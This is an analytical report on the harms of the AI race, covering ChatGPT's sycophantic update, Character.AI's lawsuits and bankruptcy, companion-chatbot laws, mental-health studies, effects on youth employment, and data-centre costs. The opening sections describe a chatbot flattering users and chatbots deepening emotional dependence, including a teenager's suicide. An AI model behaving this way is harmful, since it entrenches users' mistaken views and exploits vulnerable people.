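The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

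OpenAI quickly withdrew the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, which defenders of iterative deployment can cite in their favor. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the flattery was so obvious that people joked about it. If the model had become only a little more flattering, users would probably have been happy and OpenAI might never have noticed.

Haste explains little here, since OpenAI had run its usual tests and had a warning. Competition may still matter, because a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to give them what they like. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with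 the other person, yet participants rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that trains its model to disagree when appropriate could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

Some users had become deeply attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many of them protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

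### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including romantic ones. Its founders, who had built Google's unreleased chatbot, opened the service to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The race that ChatGPT set off therefore can't explain the launch, which is a better example of what Google had feared about releasing a chatbot.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had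 caused Sewell's death. Other families sued too, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle several of the cases, so those cases will not be decided by a jury.

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a sacrifice, since teenagers had been a large part of its audience, but the company made it only after the lawsuits, more than three years after launch.

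The company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. The service will keep running, and the buyer will receive users' data, except data from users under 18.

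Askell and colleagues expected companies to be more careful when they have to pay for the harm they cause. Character.AI's case gives this some support, because the company set its strictest limits after the lawsuits. The lawsuits may also have contributed to its bankruptcy, though running a chatbot for millions of people who don't pay is expensive anyway.

### Laws on companion chatbots

In 2025, New York and California passed laws on chatbots designed for companionship. New York's law took effect that November and requires these services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to have a published procedure for conversations about suicide, keep sexual material from users they know to be minors, and remind those minors at least every three hours to take a break.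 It also allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

These rules are modest. A reminder every three hours wouldn't reach a teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour each night, and a company may not know that a user is a minor. The right to sue could matter more, because families no longer have to rely only on older laws written for ordinary products.

### How many people might be at risk

Lawsuits describe the worst cases but can't show how common they are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

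These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people. Their numbers make a chatbot's replies important. OpenAI said that its latest model responded as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Failing in 9% of real conversations would still affect many people, although real conversations are usually easier than the test ones.

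Survey estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots vary widely with the question asked. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and that about a third had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) covered a narrower use and found that 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought advice from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93% said it had helped. That is encouraging, but users' approval doesn't establish that the advice was good, since people in OpenAI's user tests also liked the sycophantic update.

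### What the trials found

The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations about anything they liked.

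These differences had small and mixed effects. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text for people who used it briefly, but the advantage disappeared with heavy use.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. This was the most widely reported finding, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the results can't show how they would have felt without one.

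Other researchers have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2025), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching videos. Over a week of daily conversations, people also felt less lonely after each one. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, but those students' answers are a reason not to treat every emotional conversation with a chatbot as dangerous.

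A newer and larger study may explain why these results differ. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which 3,532 people used a model adjusted to encourage a relationship with the user to varying degrees. The friendlier versions were more appealing at first. Over four weeks the appeal faded, yet people became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of regular use brought no measurable benefit to their mental or social health. Chatbot conversations can therefore make people feel better the same day without improving their health over a month.

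Most participants in these trials were ordinary adults, so the trials provide little evidence about how chatbots affect a suicidal 16-year-old. Researchers can't ethically assign such a teenager to a chatbot that might make things worse. The average effect could also be close to zero even if a few people were seriously harmed.

### A chatbot built for therapy

Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing the chatbot Therabot in 2019 and trained it on conversations written with the help of mental-health specialists. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the others waited for access.

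Among people with depression, symptoms fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale for those who used Therabot and by 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. The difference is large, but people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which can exaggerate the benefit of any treatment. A comparison with ChatGPT or a human therapist would be more informative.

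The researchers also watched the conversations, contacting participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting inappropriate answers from Therabot 13 times. So even a chatbot that specialists had spent more than five years preparing needed people to step in. A company can't have staff watch over a billion users this way, but it could have them watch and step in on the small share of conversations that its systems already flag as dangerous.

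## Jobs, pay and household costs

Generative AI has made many office tasks faster, but economists have so far found little effect on average pay or total employment. The clearest sign of trouble is that young people are finding it harder to get their first jobs in occupations where AI is useful, though researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The data centres that run AI also raise some electricity bills and make phones more expensive, even for people who never use AI.

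### The first experiments

Early in 2023 two MIT economists, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ran one of the first controlled tests of ChatGPT on work tasks. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, paid them for doing well and let a random half use ChatGPT. The chatbot cut the average time by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. Two weeks later, participants who had used it in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their real jobs.

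These were short tasks that needed little knowledge of a particular company or customer. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied real work at a company that gave its customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Those with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

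Novices gained the most, about 34%, while the most experienced agents hardly gained at all. This is probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on methods those agents already knew. A later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found signs that AI can even disrupt the work of top performers.

Both studies suggested that AI would help beginners catch up. But they measured people already doing the work, and an employer whose beginners become a third faster may hire fewer of them.

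### Why faster work need not change pay

Suppose ten employees each spend a quarter of a 40-hour week writing, and AI cuts their writing time by 40%. Each saves four hours, or a tenth of the week, so nine people can now do the same amount of work. If the company can win 11% more orders, perhaps by lowering its prices, it still needs all ten. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes these opposing effects, replacement of workers and higher demand for labour, and concludes that the net result is still uncertain.

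The four hours may also never show up in the employer's accounts, because employees might spend them checking the AI's work, doing a more careful job or going home earlier.

Pay depends on bargaining as well as output. If an AI tool lets a beginner work almost as well as a veteran, the beginner's pay could rise, or the company could become less willing to pay extra for experience. Zhang told MIT News, in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity*, that the right policy would differ greatly depending on whether AI raised the wages of lower-paid workers or mostly helped people who already earned a lot.

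### Danish pay records

Denmark is a good place to study these effects because its workers took up chatbots early and the government keeps detailed monthly records of earnings and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links those records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including software development, marketing and teaching. It compares changes in earnings between workers who began using chatbots and similar workers who didn't, and makes the same comparison between workplaces.

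Two years after ChatGPT's release, the effect of chatbots on earnings and hours worked was close to zero. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction, which would be 8,000 kroner a year for someone earning 400,000 kroner. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour on days when they used one.

Users saved time, but 85% of them spent it on other tasks, according to a 2026 summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Chatbots also created work. Some teachers, for example, now had to check whether pupils had used AI for their homework. The one clear change was that users moved more often into other occupations, especially IT support and clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but too few moved to change the average.

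I would not apply this result to 2026. The records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do whole tasks that take a skilled person a day. Comparing users with non-users can also miss an effect that both groups share. If companies needed fewer marketing staff because of AI, marketers who never used a chatbot would suffer too. And a survey of people with jobs leaves out those who weren't hired.

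### The missing young workers

The dispute about young people began with American payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll processor, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

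Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three rose by about 10%. The number in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

This effect is much narrower than mass unemployment. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across all occupations in the sample. Companies were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs weren't losing them more often.

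Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern fits AI replacing beginners better than it fits a general slowdown, though people's use of one chatbot is a rough guide to what employers do.

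#### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Several other things happened at about the same time. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Companies that had learned to manage remote workers may also have found it easier to outsource junior work to countries with lower wages.

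Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, allowing for other differences between them. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

| Differences allowed for | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
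| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates therefore explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing long after rates had peaked. Education explains much more, since controlling for it halves the gap, which is then no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

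There are two possible explanations for this, and the data don't show which is right. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, in which case AI is getting part of the blame. Or, because AI is especially good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, allowing for education may remove some of AI's own effect.

Pandemic hiring only partly explains the fall. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later fall took them below it. However, the two groups had already moved differently before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method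 of calculation, and they don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

*The Broken Ladder*, by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, examines 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025 and reaches a very different conclusion. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, AI and remote work each seemed to predict the fall in junior hiring when considered separately. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI largely disappeared. One plausible reason for the effect of remote work is that beginners are harder to train when they and their colleagues work at home.

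Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and still found a gap of 15.2 points. But they counted everyone employed at a fixed set of mostly larger firms, while Lambert and Schindler counted new hires across four countries. Remote work remains a serious rival explanation until somebody runs both tests on the same data.

#### Do the companies using AI hire fewer beginners?

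Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum tested AI's effect on jobs more directly by looking at the companies that adopt it. Their data covered 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, AI World reports. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to introduce AI into its work. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from early 2023, while the number of senior staff kept growing.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had also fallen in Denmark, but that firms that adopted AI were not driving the fall.

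The American drop in hiring of beginners also began suspiciously early, in March 2023. Few companies could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within four months of its release. Companies may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, or the firms most interested in AI may have been technology firms that had hired too many people in 2021. Either explanation could hold even if AI was not yet doing beginners' jobs.

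#### France and Canada

In October 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. The pattern resembles the American one, although France has much stronger job protection, which gives employers a reason to adjust by not hiring instead of firing. In a separate survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that companies expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

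Employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could affect the work, according to Mehdi and Frenette's study for Statistics Canada, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). In Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in their number of employees.

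The agency's November 2026 study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring of young people, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is evidence against AI causing the whole decline, though a weak economy could hide a smaller effect. The Bank of Canada found that people in highly exposed occupations had become more likely to be unemployed, mostly because those looking for work took longer to find it. But it measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

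#### A million and a half office jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, gives the largest number in this debate. It estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. The report is by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the totals as about 31.9 million jobs instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

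A trend line is a weak basis for estimating what employment would otherwise have been. The American workforce is ageing and immigration has fallen, so employment growth might have slowed anyway. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI but show a much smaller gap. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the whole economy it had hardly changed.

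The latest monthly figures don't show a collapse in office work. Professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs first reported for October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that finance and professional services also led a rise in job openings that month. One good month proves little, especially since the government later revised its recent hiring figures down.

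AI probably explains some of the American gap, because the gap is concentrated among beginners and in work that people hand over to AI. But 19% is not an estimate of AI's effect, which could be far smaller. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* goes further, calling claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

### Unemployment, freelancers and call centres

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. That month, employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year and prices rose nearly 4%, so the average worker's pay bought about 1% less.

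Low unemployment rules out mass job losses from AI so far, but AI could still have harmed young people in ways the unemployment rate doesn't measure. A graduate who takes a job in a café instead of an office counts as employed, and one who stays at university counts as neither employed nor unemployed. The fall in the value of pay doesn't prove that AI has done harm, because inflation has many causes.

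Freelancers should feel the effects sooner, because a client can just stop ordering work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance website Upwork in the months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in the occupations ChatGPT affected most, such as copy-editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month than comparable freelancers in other occupations, and earned about 5% less. A good record didn't protect them. On another freelance platform, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that advertisements for writing, coding and similar work fell by 21% relative to advertisements for work that needs more manual skill.

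Studies of freelance work can compare conditions before and after ChatGPT's release more clearly than studies of ordinary employment, because freelance contracts are short and clients could start using ChatGPT immediately. But some clients may have moved to other websites or given the work to their own staff, and someone who freelances on the side can lose a contract without losing their livelihood.

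Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had found such large gains for novices in call centres. In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Outsourcing can't easily explain it, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total. Online self-service may also have reduced the need for agents, but it had been spreading for years while employment grew.

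In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. A fall of 5.3% over almost three years is slow enough for many people to leave by choice, but the slow pace is less help to a worker whose town has one large employer.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres, which are buildings full of computers, used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, made that estimate in 2024 and projected a share of between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The figures also cover other uses of data centres, such as video streaming and online shopping. AI accounts for only part of the total but much of the growth.

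Data centres' demand for electricity can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and its customers use 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so each pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data centre then adds 25% to demand. If the existing wires can carry the extra power, everyone's charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new lines and spreads the cost equally, the charge rises to 12 cents.

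Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. They attributed most of the increases to other causes, such as replacing old equipment, wildfires and the price of natural gas. They also warned that the pattern might not last once grids ran out of spare capacity.

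PJM runs the largest power grid in the United States, which serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions in which power station operators promise to be available when demand is highest, and customers pay for those promises through their bills. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year starting in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor, which checks that the auctions are fair, recalculated the result without existing and planned data centres and attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to them.

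That would be about $140 a person for the year if everyone in the region shared it equally. Households don't pay all of it, because businesses, including data centres, get bills too. The monitor attributed $23.1 billion over three auctions to data centres, almost half the total. Much of this was for data centres not yet built, so families were paying to prepare for demand that might never come.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Berkeley researchers looked backwards, across the whole country, at years when most grids still had room. The market monitor looked at one crowded region and at only one part of the bill. Estimates of the future fall between a nuisance and a serious expense:

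- Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's research agency found in 2024 that they were paying their fair share of costs, but that by 2040 their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill, before inflation.
- Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average cost of generating electricity in the US by 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia.

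Whether data centres raise a particular family's bill therefore depends mostly on where it lives and on how the local regulator divides the costs.

### Dearer phones

Unlike electricity, memory chips trade on a world market. AI computers need large amounts of fast memory. A few manufacturers make it, using much of the same equipment that makes memory for phones and laptops. The market research company IDC says that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available capacity. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026, IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% that year. It expected sales to shops of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%, and to fall again in 2027.

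Buyers of cheap phones lose most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones costing under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and the maker has little profit to give up. Dropping these models also raises the average price, even if no phone's price changes. If a shop that sells a $150 phone and a $650 phone stops selling the cheaper one, its average rises from $400 to $650. So the 29% figure overstates the increase for someone buying the same phone as last year. But a family that could afford only the $150 phone is worse off than the average suggests.

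### What the boom adds to the economy

But building data centres also adds to economic output. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that it had raised American output by about 0.3% so far. That is small for one of the largest investment booms in the country's peacetime history, because most of the money goes on imports. When a company in the US buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, for example, the production counts towards Taiwan's output.

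Rising share prices have roughly doubled the effect, to about 0.6%, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is around $180 billion a year. Most of the gain in wealth goes to people with large shareholdings, while higher electricity bills take a larger proportion of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. Furman calls the signs that AI has made the economy more productive "debatable and not large", which agrees with what Humlum and Vestergaard found in Danish pay.

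### Racing or serving customers

The race doesn't account for all of these costs, because a single AI company with a billion weekly users would also need huge data centres. Answering users' questions takes electricity and memory, and how much depends on demand. Training new models takes them too, but competition matters more there, because a developer that expects a rival to release a better model next month has a reason to train its own sooner and on more chips. None of the estimates of bills, phone prices or output separates these two uses, and the companies don't publish the figures needed to do so.

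AI affects jobs mostly because employers want to use it. They buy it to save time or money, and 43% of the workers in the Danish study had employers who encouraged them to use it. Competition between developers probably made good tools available sooner and at lower prices. That may have given young people less time to choose another course or career, but nobody has measured how much less.

The race shows most clearly in what companies reserve before they need it. Askell and colleagues expected the first companies to secure scarce chips, and long-term orders for memory do that, whether or not the buyer is trying to keep the chips from a rival. Companies also reserve electricity early. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators made new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell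 by more than half, from about 30 gigawatts to 13, because companies were unwilling to pay for what they had requested.
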